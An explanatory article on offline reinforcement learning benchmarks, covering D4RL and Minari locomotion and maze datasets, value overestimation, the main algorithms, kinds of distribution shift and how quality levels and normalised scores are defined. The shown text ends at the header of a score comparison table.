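# Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks for MuJoCo locomotion and maze navigation: what they measure and what they show about safety under distribution shift

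## What offline reinforcement learning is and what can shift

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with control. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and acts in the environment only after training. Researchers compare offline methods mostly on simulated walking robots and mazes, above all in D4RL, a suite of datasets and tasks from 2020 whose maintained successor is Minari. A method's score reflects the reward that its trained policy collects in the simulator. Whether a high score is evidence of safe behaviour under changed conditions depends a good deal on which conditions change.

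### The hopper

The hopper, one of the D4RL robots, is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. It is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page documents its current version. At each time step, the program reads a *state*, eleven numbers that give the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It then outputs an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the three joints. The simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns the next state and a *reward*. The reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An *episode* ends early if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated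 seconds.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode. A hopper that stands still for eight seconds gets about 1,000, and one that travels at two metres per second throughout gets about 3,000. One that moves forward at that speed but falls after 50 steps gets about 150. The fall itself carries no penalty, but the robot receives no reward after it.

A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the dataset, which could be a trained agent, a scripted planner, a person or a mixture. A *value function*, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With an accurate $Q$, an agent can simply choose the action with the highest value in every state.

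### Why anyone would learn from a fixed dataset

A hopper that learns online falls many times, which does no harm in a simulator. Elsewhere, trial and error can be "costly, time consuming, or even irresponsible", Tucker and Levine (2020) write in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *D4RL*, a blog post about the benchmark, Fu (2020) argues that a program should not make its beginner's mistakes while driving a car or treating hospital patients. But hospitals already have records of past treatment, with the physicians' decisions as the actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard tutorial, that old data can be reused for new tasks. A cooking robot that has made onion soup with meat and another soup with carrots might learn to make onion-and-carrot soup from its old recordings alone.

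Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the behaviour policy, which requires acting differently from it in some states. Training therefore has to estimate what would have happened under actions that were not taken. No algorithm can discover good behaviour if the data contain no trace of it. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming adequate coverage, but concede that they know of no useful formal condition for when coverage is adequate.

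### The central failure

Many offline methods estimate $Q$ by repeating one step, the Bellman update. For every recorded transition, in which action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. A neural network represents $Q$, and training moves its output towards the right-hand side. Because torques are continuous, it is impossible to check every $a'$, so a second network, the policy, learns to output the action with the highest estimated value.

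The maximum over actions causes the problem. The reward and the next state come from the data, but $a'$ ranges over all possible actions, including those that never occur in the data. For these actions, the network's output is an estimate that no observation has corrected. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum selects the high ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error and points out that maximisation creates an upward bias even if the estimates are not biased upward to begin with.

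An invented example shows how fast the error grows. Suppose a hopper in a steady gait earns 3 points per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true value of continuing is then 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Suppose also that the network has learned exactly this value for the recorded actions. In each state, the robot could instead make a violent kick that is not in the data. The kick would topple it and is worth almost nothing, but the network values it at 33, ten per cent more than the recorded action.

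- The first update sets the value of the recorded action to 3 + 0.9 × 33 = 32.7, where the correct answer is 30.
- The network generalises, so its guess for the kick rises as well. If the kick stays ten per cent ahead, it now stands at about 36.
- The next update gives 3 + 0.9 × 36, or about 35.4, and so on. The estimates settle only at 300, ten times the truth.

If the guess is twenty per cent too high, the estimates never settle, because each round multiplies the estimate by 1.08 and adds 3. The constant percentage is a simplification, but the same feedback loop occurs in practice. The policy picks the kick in every state because the kick has the highest estimated value, and the robot falls over at once.

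An online learner would try the kick, fall, and lower its estimate of the kick's value, but an offline learner can't make this correction because it can't try the kick. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result an "overestimation cascade". The usual stabilisers from online learning, such as training two value networks or using more data, reduce the error only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

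The failure is easy to reproduce on the benchmark robots. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two hopper agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, but let only one collect that data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they gave an agent a million transitions from an expert, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure on expert data from the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. Returns were negative while the estimated values were enormous, and a larger dataset did not help.

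*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that a learner trained on hopper data from a half-trained agent overestimated its policy's value by about 26 trillion, even though it took the lower of two value estimates, a standard precaution. Using twenty estimates reduced the error to 885,000. The paper also reports scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm, scored 30.5 when it learned offline from random half-cheetah behaviour and −1.9 when it learned from expert behaviour. Plain imitation scored 2.1 and 107.0 respectively. This pattern fits the explanation well, because random data are poor but cover many actions, which leaves the learner less to guess about than expert data, which are excellent but narrow.

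### Remedies and the algorithms that use them

The remedies fall roughly into three families. The first keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions, so the update seldom uses value estimates for other actions. The second leaves the policy unconstrained but lowers the estimated value of unseen actions, so the policy is less likely to choose them. The third learns only from actions in the data and never estimates the value of any others. All three are pessimistic in the sense that they avoid or mark down whatever the data do not cover, and this can limit performance. Levine and colleagues note that if the behaviour policy acted at random, a learner that must match its action probabilities has to act nearly at random too, even where the data would support a much better policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists other approaches, including methods that learn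 several models of the environment and penalise actions for which the models' predictions differ.

Seven algorithms recur in the benchmark literature:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions, ignores rewards, and serves as the basic baseline.
- TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds an imitation term to the online algorithm TD3, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action and $\lambda$ sets the balance.
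- ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is TD3+BC with design choices from later work added on.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions, so that under the paper's assumptions the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value.
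- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimates how good the better recorded actions in each state are, and then imitates the recorded actions with extra weight on the good ones.
- Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) also imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated value, which keeps the policy near the data without an explicit constraint.
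- Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses no value function and trains a sequence model to predict the next action from the recent history and a desired return.

IQL replaces the troublesome maximum with an estimate of each state's value, fitted by least squares with uneven weights on the errors. Suppose the recorded actions in some state are worth 10 and 20, equally often. Ordinary least squares gives 15. If shortfalls below an action's value count nine times as much as overshoots, the answer is 19, which is close to the value of the best recorded action and requires no guess about the value of an unrecorded action.

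### Four kinds of shift

In offline RL, "distribution shift" refers to any difference between the data a policy was trained on and the conditions it is used in. At least four things can shift, and protecting against one does not necessarily protect against another.

*Action shift* is the difference between what the learned policy does and what the behaviour policy did in the same states. It causes problems during training, through the Bellman update, and the remedies above target it directly.

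*State shift* occurs when the policy is in use and its own actions carry the robot into states missing from the data. Training does not reveal it, because the updates use only recorded states. Even a policy that imitates the data well is vulnerable. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound in which a cloned policy's expected mistakes grow with the square of the episode length, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where the policy makes more mistakes. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent on familiar states, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, ignoring a constant. If the learner could also get correct labels for the states it visits, the bound would be one mistake.

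State shift is measurable in trained agents. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) compared the states and actions in a dataset with those of a CQL agent trained on it, and found clear differences. Fujimoto and Gu ran trained policies for ten episodes and looked at the worst episode. Policies trained online varied little, but every offline method they tested had episodes far below its own average. They suspect that state shift causes these low-scoring episodes, which lead them to doubt that average scores are enough for safety-critical uses.

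*Environment shift* means that the physics, sensors or actuators change after training. For example, the hopper's foot may wear smooth, a motor may weaken, or an angle sensor may start to read two degrees high. Staying close to the training data is then a weaker safeguard, because the data were collected before the change.

*Goal or population shift* means that the task, or the people or things that generate the data, differ between recording and use. Tucker and Levine mention recordings of human drivers, which may show how to drive well but not how to reach a particular address. Fu describes medical records in which only the very sick receive a medicine and many of them die, while the mildly ill survive without it. A naive learner could learn from these records that the medicine kills. This is strictly a gap in coverage, but it would do the most harm if a hospital with a different mix of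 patients adopted the policy.

Standard benchmark scoring tests a policy under action shift and state shift, because the trained policy chooses its own actions in the simulator and those actions affect which states it reaches. The environment stays fixed, with the same simulated robot used for data collection and testing. The Farama Foundation page lists settings that anyone could change, such as the robot's model file or the number of physics steps per action, but standard scoring leaves them unchanged. The goal also stays fixed in the walking tasks and varies only in a limited way in the mazes.

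### Why the tests run in simulators

The suite uses simulation to evaluate methods meant for real recorded data. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the suite, agrees that real-world evaluation would be ideal but calls simulation a compromise, because a new policy takes actions the recordings lack and a real dataset alone cannot supply its score. Running the policy on the real system could supply one, but that is hard to standardise, and most laboratories have no vehicle to test on.

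The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate the reward a new policy would have earned, often by reweighting the recorded episodes. The weights multiply from step to step. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 100-step episode gets a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate the estimate. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 advertising competition that relied on off-policy evaluation, in which the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline despite a dataset of unprecedented size.

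Each D4RL task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator already in wide use. Any laboratory can then measure a policy's return accurately and cheaply, but only in that simulator.

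## How the locomotion datasets and their quality levels are made

Fu and colleagues made D4RL's locomotion datasets by training agents online with soft actor-critic (SAC) for each of three simulated robots and recording their behaviour at different skill levels. Each dataset is named after its robot and skill level, such as hopper-medium. They included these tasks mainly for consistency with earlier papers, which had used the same robots and similar recordings.

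### The three robots

All three robots move in a vertical plane and earn reward for moving forward. Hopper, described above, has one leg. Walker2d has two legs, and *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) lists its parts as a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with nine body parts and eight joints, six of which the policy controls. For both Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the policy takes 17 numbers as input and outputs six torques.

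The robots have different reward functions, which affects nearly every number below. Hopper and Walker2d get their forward speed plus 1 point for each step they stay upright, and a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah gets only its speed minus a penalty for large torques, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so it can flip onto its back and keep going. Its return therefore depends almost entirely on speed, while the other two robots' returns also depend on how long they go before falling.

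Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward, the next state and two flags. One flag marks a terminal state such as a fall, and the other marks the cut-off at 1,000 steps, as *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) describes. A learner needs to tell these apart. A fall ends the reward, so the Bellman update counts the future as zero, but at a cut-off the robot is still running and only the recording stops. If a half-cheetah earns 12 points per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, continuing from its last recorded state is worth about 1,200, but a program that mistakes the cut-off for a fall would learn a value of 12. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minari*, the paper on D4RL's successor, that this mistake biases value estimates.

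### One kind of training run, several datasets

An SAC agent starts with random network weights and improves by acting. It stores every transition in a *replay buffer* and learns from samples of that buffer. D4RL's levels are different ways of recording this process:

- **Random:** an untrained network controls the robot for a million steps.
- **Medium:** the researchers stop training early, freeze the agent, and record a million steps of its behaviour.
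- **Medium-replay:** the dataset is the replay buffer itself, from the first step of training until the agent reaches the medium level.
- **Expert:** the researchers train an agent to completion and then record a million steps.
- **Medium-expert:** the dataset joins equal amounts of medium and expert data, about two million steps in all.
- **Full-replay:** the dataset is the buffer of a complete training run. The 2020 paper does not list this level, but recent papers such as *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) use it.

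A medium dataset records an agent at one level of skill, while a medium-replay dataset records the same kind of agent as it learns, from its first uncoordinated movements up to the medium level. Fu and colleagues expected methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour to do badly when the data contain many poor trajectories. They added medium-expert, which earlier work lacked, to test how methods perform on data from a mixture of policies.

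A frozen SAC agent still varies its actions, because for each state it outputs a bell curve over torques and samples an action from it. The recorded hopper's movements therefore vary around its usual gait, which gives an offline learner a narrow range of alternative actions to compare.

### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{reference return} - \text{random return}}$$

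The random return is the average over 100 episodes in which the agent picks torques uniformly at random. For the locomotion tasks, the reference return comes from an SAC agent trained online. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists both values for each robot, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Robot | Random return (score 0) | Reference return (score 100) | Return per point of score | Score for standing still for 1,000 steps |
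|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20.3 | 3,234.3 | 32.5 | 31 |
| HalfCheetah | −280.2 | 12,135.0 | 124.2 | 2 |
| Walker2d | 1.6 | 4,592.3 | 45.9 | 22 |

Fu and colleagues measured a return of 923.5 for behaviour cloning on the original hopper-medium data. The numerator is 923.5 + 20.3, or about 944, and the denominator is 3,234.3 + 20.3, or about 3,255. Their ratio, multiplied by 100, gives a score of 29.0.

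That is slightly worse than a hopper that never moves, which scores 31. A hopper that moves at the reference agent's pace, earning about 3.2 points per step, gets the same score if it falls after roughly 310 steps, or two and a half seconds. The score therefore does not distinguish a robot that stands still without falling from one that moves fast and soon falls. This ambiguity mostly disappears for HalfCheetah, because standing still earns nothing.

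A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that beats the reference agent scores above 100. Fu and colleagues report a hopper policy trained by behavioral cloning with a return of 3,621.2, which is a normalized score of 111.9. A score of 100 only matches the level of one particular agent, so it is a poor guide to how well the robot could move.

### How good "medium" is

The D4RL paper gives no figure for how early the researchers stopped training the medium agents. The figure usually given is about one third of the expert's performance. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this figure and refers to the D4RL repository for details. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* repeat it. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame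 Dropping* (2023) gives about half.

Readers can check this, because that last paper and *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) both publish dataset statistics. The table below combines their figures for version 2 (v2), the version that most recent papers use. The step counts for the medium datasets are rounded, and the scores and episode lengths are calculated from the other columns.

| Dataset (v2) | Steps | Episodes | Steps per episode | Mean return (score) | Best return (score) |
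|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,000,000 | 2,186 | 457 | 1,422 (44) | 3,222 (100) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 402,000 | 2,041 | 197 | 467 (15) | 3,193 (99) |
| HalfCheetah medium | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,770 (41) | 5,309 (45) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 202,000 | 202 | 1,000 | 3,093 (27) | 4,985 (42) |
| HalfCheetah expert | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,656 (88) | 11,252 (93) |
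| Walker2d medium | 1,000,000 | 1,190 | 840 | 2,852 (62) | 4,227 (92) |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 302,000 | 1,093 | 276 | 683 (15) | 4,132 (90) |

The medium datasets all average more than a third of the reference return. Hopper and HalfCheetah average somewhat above 40 per cent, and Walker2d averages 62 per cent. The researchers may have aimed for "about one third", but that figure poorly describes the data people now train on.

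The "medium" label also covers three policies that fall short in different ways. The medium hopper mainly lacks balance: it earns about 3.1 points per step while it is up, close to the reference agent's 3.2, but falls after 457 steps on average. The medium half-cheetah is slow, earning 4.8 points per step against the reference agent's 12.1. The medium walker has some of both problems, with 3.4 points per step against 4.6 and an average episode of 840 steps. An algorithm that improves on hopper-medium has therefore mostly learned to avoid falling, while one that improves on halfcheetah-medium has learned to run faster.

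The medium hopper's return depends so much on when it falls that its episodes range from 316 to 3,222, which is almost the reference level. A learner that could pick out the best episodes would have near-expert demonstrations in a dataset labelled medium. It would not have them on HalfCheetah, where the best medium episode scores only 45. The hopper data also have a strong length bias, meaning that longer episodes are better, and this can teach a policy to stay upright even without a meaningful reward.

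The label "expert" is also loose. The HalfCheetah expert data average a score of 88, and their best episode reaches only 93, so a policy that exactly reproduced this dataset would not score 100. The randomness in SAC's actions may account for part of the gap.

Even basic statistics depend on how one reads the files. For hopper medium-replay, the table uses the figures from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, which are 2,041 episodes with an average return of 467. *Skill Decision Transformer* reports 1,801 episodes with an average of 529. The total reward is about 953,000 in both cases, so the second count probably leaves out some 240 episodes in which the robot fell almost immediately.

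### Sizes and versions

The size of a medium-replay dataset is a by-product of training. It equals the number of steps the agent took to reach the medium level, so a new training run produces a new size. D4RL's developers later replaced the locomotion datasets, and the buffers grew:

| Medium-replay dataset | Steps in the 2020 paper | Steps in v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 200,920 | 402,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 101,000 | 202,000 |
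| Walker2d | 100,930 | 302,000 |

According to the changelog in the D4RL repository, the v2 datasets "fixed Hopper's performance" and repaired the fields that store the simulator's joint positions and velocities. Results on hopper-medium-replay-v0 and hopper-medium-replay-v2 therefore come from different recordings, and the learner trained on v2 had twice as much data. It is hard to tell which comparisons are fair when papers leave out the version suffix.

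Some papers misstate the size of the medium-replay datasets. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses v2 and describes medium-replay as one million samples, which is two and a half to five times the actual number. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives almost three million. The error matters because medium-replay is the smallest of the standard levels as well as the most varied. Someone who believes it has a million steps will blame a poor result on the quality of the data when the quantity may be at fault.

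The original hopper medium-expert dataset was very probably expert data plus the medium-replay buffer, about five sixths expert, rather than an equal mixture of medium and expert data. The 2020 paper lists it at two million steps, but *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counted 1,199,953 after leaving out a few samples at episode cut-offs. The same paper counted 999,034 steps of hopper expert data and 200,918 of hopper medium-replay, which add up to one less than that total. The same one-step difference appears for Walker2d between the medium-expert count and the sum of the medium and expert counts.

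The hopper medium-expert dataset was probably a much less even mixture than its name implied, which would help explain an odd result in the first D4RL tests. Fu and colleagues considered mixtures of policies hard for every algorithm they tested. They found that the algorithms did roughly as well on medium-expert data as on medium data alone, "except for hopper", where plain behavioral cloning scored 111.9.

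### Minari's locomotion data

The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains Minari, an open-source Python library and public collection of datasets. Younis and colleagues count 338 datasets with 55 million steps, covering robots, mazes, Atari games and web pages. Their main complaint about D4RL is that nobody can regenerate its data exactly. D4RL depends on versions of the simulator software that no one maintains any more, and its files do not store the settings that produced them.

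A Minari dataset can store the specification of its environment, the random seeds, and the required software versions, so the library can rebuild the environment in which the agent collected the data. This protects against an accidental environment shift. MuJoCo computes motion numerically, so the same policy can produce different motion under another version of the simulator. A changed time limit can also make scores incomparable, and users couldn't detect the change from a plain file of transitions. Users of old D4RL files have to partly trust that the test robot matches the one in the data.

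Minari includes regenerated versions of D4RL's maze and manipulation tasks, but its locomotion data are new. The developers trained fresh SAC agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and saved copies at points in training where the return had levelled off. The three tiers, *simple*, *medium* and *expert*, each contain data from one frozen agent. None of them corresponds to D4RL's medium-replay.

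Kallinteris's *Simple*, the documentation page for the lowest hopper tier, describes an agent that trained for one million steps and "hops slowly, while remaining mostly upright". The dataset has 999,206 steps in 1,952 episodes, an average of 512 steps each, so on average the agent falls about halfway to the 1,000-step limit. Kallinteris's *Expert*, the page for the top hopper tier, describes a very fast agent that trained for 25 million steps. Its dataset has 999,164 steps in 1,086 episodes, so at least one episode in thirteen must have ended early. The Walker2d expert is steadier, with 999,190 steps in 1,000 episodes according to Kallinteris's *Expert* page for that robot.

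Minari uses the same formula for its scores but different reference points. Its random return is an average over 50 episodes, and its reference return is the average of the expert dataset. Minari's experts are also stronger than D4RL's reference agents, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d. Younis and colleagues state that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

On HalfCheetah, Minari's reference return is about 16,260, or 1.34 times D4RL's. If random behaviour earns the same return in both suites, a return of 12,135 scores 100 in D4RL but only about 75 in Minari. On Walker2d, a D4RL score of 100 becomes about 67. A paper that switched from D4RL to Minari could therefore report lower scores for robots that run just as fast.

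The tier names in Minari and D4RL do not match either. Behaviour cloning imitates the data it is trained on, so its score roughly indicates how good a single-agent dataset is. In Minari's own tests, policies cloned from the medium datasets scored 95 on HalfCheetah, 95 on Hopper and 91 on Walker2d. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Still, 95 on Minari's HalfCheetah scale is a return of more than 15,000, well above that of D4RL's reference agent, so Minari's "medium" HalfCheetah agent outperforms D4RL's "expert". On Hopper, even a policy cloned from the simple tier scored 83.

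Other suites define quality levels differently, so "medium" has no fixed meaning across them. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) introduced a version of the benchmark in which the policy sees camera images. It saved an agent every 10,000 frames and used the first one that consistently passed a set threshold as its "medium" agent. The NeoRL suite has low, medium and high levels and uses data from more cautious policies to resemble real-world practice. Qiao and colleagues note that it offers each level in sets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories.

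### What a quality level measures

In all these suites, quality levels rank trained agents by average return alone, which is a reasonable measure of competence at the task but a weaker guide to safety. For example, in Minari's data for Ant, a four-legged robot, the medium agent walks quickly and stably, while the higher-ranked expert gallops fast but sometimes falls.

A dataset's quality level is also a weak guide to how hard the data are to learn from. Records of driving or medical treatment don't come from stopping a training algorithm early, and they can be imperfect in ways that average return doesn't measure.

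The locomotion datasets differ from data collected from several people with different habits. Two physicians may treat the same condition in different but effective ways, and a policy that averages their actions may do something neither would recommend. A single SAC agent has one preferred action in each state, with some random spread around it. Medium-expert data mix two agents, while medium-replay data mix hundreds of versions of one agent, most of which perform poorly because they are early in training. Fu and colleagues also made sure that the networks they trained could represent the behaviour of the partially trained agents, and they point out that real behaviour gives no such guarantee.

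Researchers call data heteroskedastic when the recorded behaviour varies a lot in some states and little in others, as with a driver who is precise on motorways and erratic in car parks. The locomotion data contain some of this because the randomness of SAC's actions changes from state to state, but it is neither controlled nor reported at any quality level. Two datasets with the same average return could therefore come from policies that are skilled in completely different states.

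**Systematic mistakes.** Random errors are useful to an offline learner. If the hopper sometimes pushes slightly too hard and sometimes slightly too softly, the learner can tell from the rewards which was better. A person who follows a wrong rule makes the same error every time, so the records contain no better action for comparison. A medium agent also has consistent faults, which is why the hopper keeps falling. But because the agent picks its actions with some randomness, its data always include a few alternatives to each faulty action, which human records may lack.

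The locomotion robots start each episode in almost the same posture, and for Hopper and Walker2d the recording stops when the robot falls. No dataset for these two robots, from random to expert, therefore includes examples of getting up again. Hopper's recordings stop at a tilt of about 11 degrees, so larger tilts are outside the data at every quality level. Expert data may contain even fewer examples of recovering from a stumble than medium data, since an expert agent rarely stumbles.

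A large number of steps does not make up for this lack of variety. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven methods on different fractions of halfcheetah-medium. With a tenth of the data, or 100 episodes, every method came within 2.4 points of its score on the full million steps. Behaviour cloning went from 42.1 to 42.5. The other 900 episodes mostly repeat the same running behaviour.

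Fu and colleagues acknowledged that data from agents trained by reinforcement learning do not reflect the mixed nature of data collected in practice, and that benchmarks built mostly on such data "can give a misleading sense of progress". They therefore added other kinds of tasks to D4RL, including mazes in which a scripted planner guides the recorded behaviour towards goals that may differ from the one in the test.

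## How the maze datasets are made and what they test

Except for the random datasets, D4RL's locomotion data come from agents trained on the same task that the benchmark scores. In the mazes, the scripted planner usually sends the robot to a goal other than the test goal, so a learner has to work out its route from recordings of other trips. A log of ordinary driving is similar, because the drivers weren't demonstrating the trip that the learner will have to make.

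### The ball, the ant and the score

In Maze2D, the simpler of the two tasks, a ball rolls through a flat maze and the policy pushes it with a two-dimensional force. AntMaze replaces the ball with the "ant", a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, so the policy has to walk as well as navigate. Both tasks come in three layouts. Umaze is a single U-shaped corridor, while medium and large have branching corridors. For Maze2D, Fu and colleagues recorded one million steps in umaze, two million in medium and four million in large. For AntMaze, they recorded one million steps for each dataset.

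The ant earns 1 point when it reaches the goal and nothing before that, so a learner gets no sign that it is getting closer. Each episode's return is 1 or 0, and the normalised score is the percentage of episodes in which the ant reaches the goal. SAC, trained online in the simulator, scored 0 on every AntMaze task, which fits the authors' remark that high-reward states in the mazes are hard to find by exploration. Training on recorded journeys avoids the need to find those states by exploration.

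In Maze2D, the ball earns a point for every step it spends at the goal. A score of 100 corresponds to the return of the controller that collected the data, so a policy that reaches the goal sooner than the controller scores above 100.

### How a planner records the data

To collect data for the ball, a script draws a goal at random, and the planner lists waypoints along the path to it. A controller pushes the ball towards the first waypoint and switches to the next once the ball is close enough. When the ball reaches the goal, the script draws a new goal. For the ant, Fu and colleagues first trained a policy to walk to a nearby point and then used the same planner to choose the points.

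The ant datasets differ in where the script sends the robot:

- In the fixed-goal dataset, antmaze-umaze, the ant always walks from one start to one goal.
- In the "play" datasets, it walks between hand-picked places, which need not include the test goal.
- In the "diverse" datasets, both the start and the goal are random.

Medium and large mazes come only in the play and diverse versions.

The controller keeps a record of which waypoints it has passed, but the learner can't access it. Suppose the ball reaches a T-junction many times, and its goal lies to the left on half of those visits and to the right on the rest. The recorded position and velocity are the same in both cases, but the pushes are opposite. A network that imitates the pushes by least squares outputs their average and steers the ball into the wall. A network that picks one of the recorded directions at random does better,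 but on a route with five such junctions it makes every turn correctly in only one of 32 attempts on average. Real logs have the same gap, since a taxi's position doesn't show where the passenger asked to go. Fu and colleagues add that the controller's hidden record biases any algorithm that has to estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action.

### Stitching

Fu and colleagues designed the mazes to test stitching, which means combining pieces of different trajectories into a route that no single trajectory contains. For example, one trajectory might run from A through B to D, and another from E through B to C. To get from A to C in the test, the agent must join the A-to-B part of the first trajectory to the B-to-C part of the second.

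A value function can join them through the Bellman update. This example uses $\gamma$ = 0.9 and treats neighbouring letters as one step apart.

- On the first pass through the data, only the step from B to C earns a reward, so its value becomes 1 and all other values stay at 0.
- On the second pass, the update for the step from A to B looks up the best action at B. That is the step to C, worth 1, even though the recording that began at A went on to D. The step from A to B is now worth 0.9.
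- The finished policy goes from A to B because that step has a positive value, and at B it prefers C, worth 1, to D, worth 0.

The reward has propagated back from one trajectory into another. If A were ten steps before B, the reward would take ten passes to reach A and would be discounted to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Behaviour cloning can't do this, and at B it would go towards D half the time. A method that rates each trajectory by its own total reward also fails, because the trajectory from A has a total reward of zero.

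According to *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024), researchers use "stitching" for at least three abilities. One is choosing a rare but short path over a common long one. Another is evaluating and repeatedly improving policies other than the one that collected the data. The third, which the example illustrates, is connecting a start and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory. Collecting more data with the same policies does not remove the need for this third ability, because none of those policies ever makes the whole trip.

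The example is simpler than the real task, where two recorded ants may pass the same spot but never with exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so their trajectories don't share a state. The value network has to treat the two visits as similar enough for the reward to pass between them. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call this generalised stitching, as opposed to exact stitching through a shared state. They tested both kinds with online learners that move boxes around a grid. Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the returns of whole trajectories without the Bellman update, could also stitch to some extent. Methods that used the Bellman update did slightly better, but network size mattered much more.

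When Ghugare and colleagues gave Decision Transformer more layers, or ten times as much maze data, its stitching barely improved. This is compatible with Bortkiewicz and colleagues' result, since they enlarged a value network, which Decision Transformer doesn't have.

### D4RL's mazes may not require it

Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing in the D4RL mazes already occur together in the recordings. A policy can therefore score well without stitching together parts of different recordings. To test stitching, they recorded new data in the same layouts but confined each data-collecting policy to one region, then chose starts and goals from different regions. Decision Transformer and RvS, which imitates recorded actions given a desired outcome, both performed poorly.

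To address this, they changed the goals in the training examples. For a recorded action and its goal, they looked for another trajectory that passes near that goal and used a later point on it as the new goal. The action is still a sensible first move towards the new goal, and the policy now trains on a combination of action and goal that no single recorded trajectory contains. This improved RvS on five of six tasks.

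Plain behaviour cloning scored 0 on D4RL's large ant mazes in 2020. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) trained a goal-conditioned version, which receives the goal as an extra input and learns which actions led where. It scored 41 on large-diverse and 39 on large-play. The two experiments used different versions of the data and different code, so the gap isn't exact. But it also suggests that a good part of AntMaze's difficulty for imitation is that the policy isn't given the goal. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which uses one policy to choose intermediate subgoals and another to move the joints, still scored much higher, with 87 on both datasets.

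### Old scores and new ones

Minari's developers rebuilt the AntMaze data on current software, following D4RL's original procedures. In the new recordings, the ant reaches its goal more than 80 per cent of the time. The table compares the scores Fu and colleagues reported in 2020 with those Younis and colleagues measured on the rebuilt data.

| Dataset | BC, 2020 | BC, Minari | CQL, 2020 | CQL, Minari | AWAC, Minari |
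|---|---|---|---|---|---|
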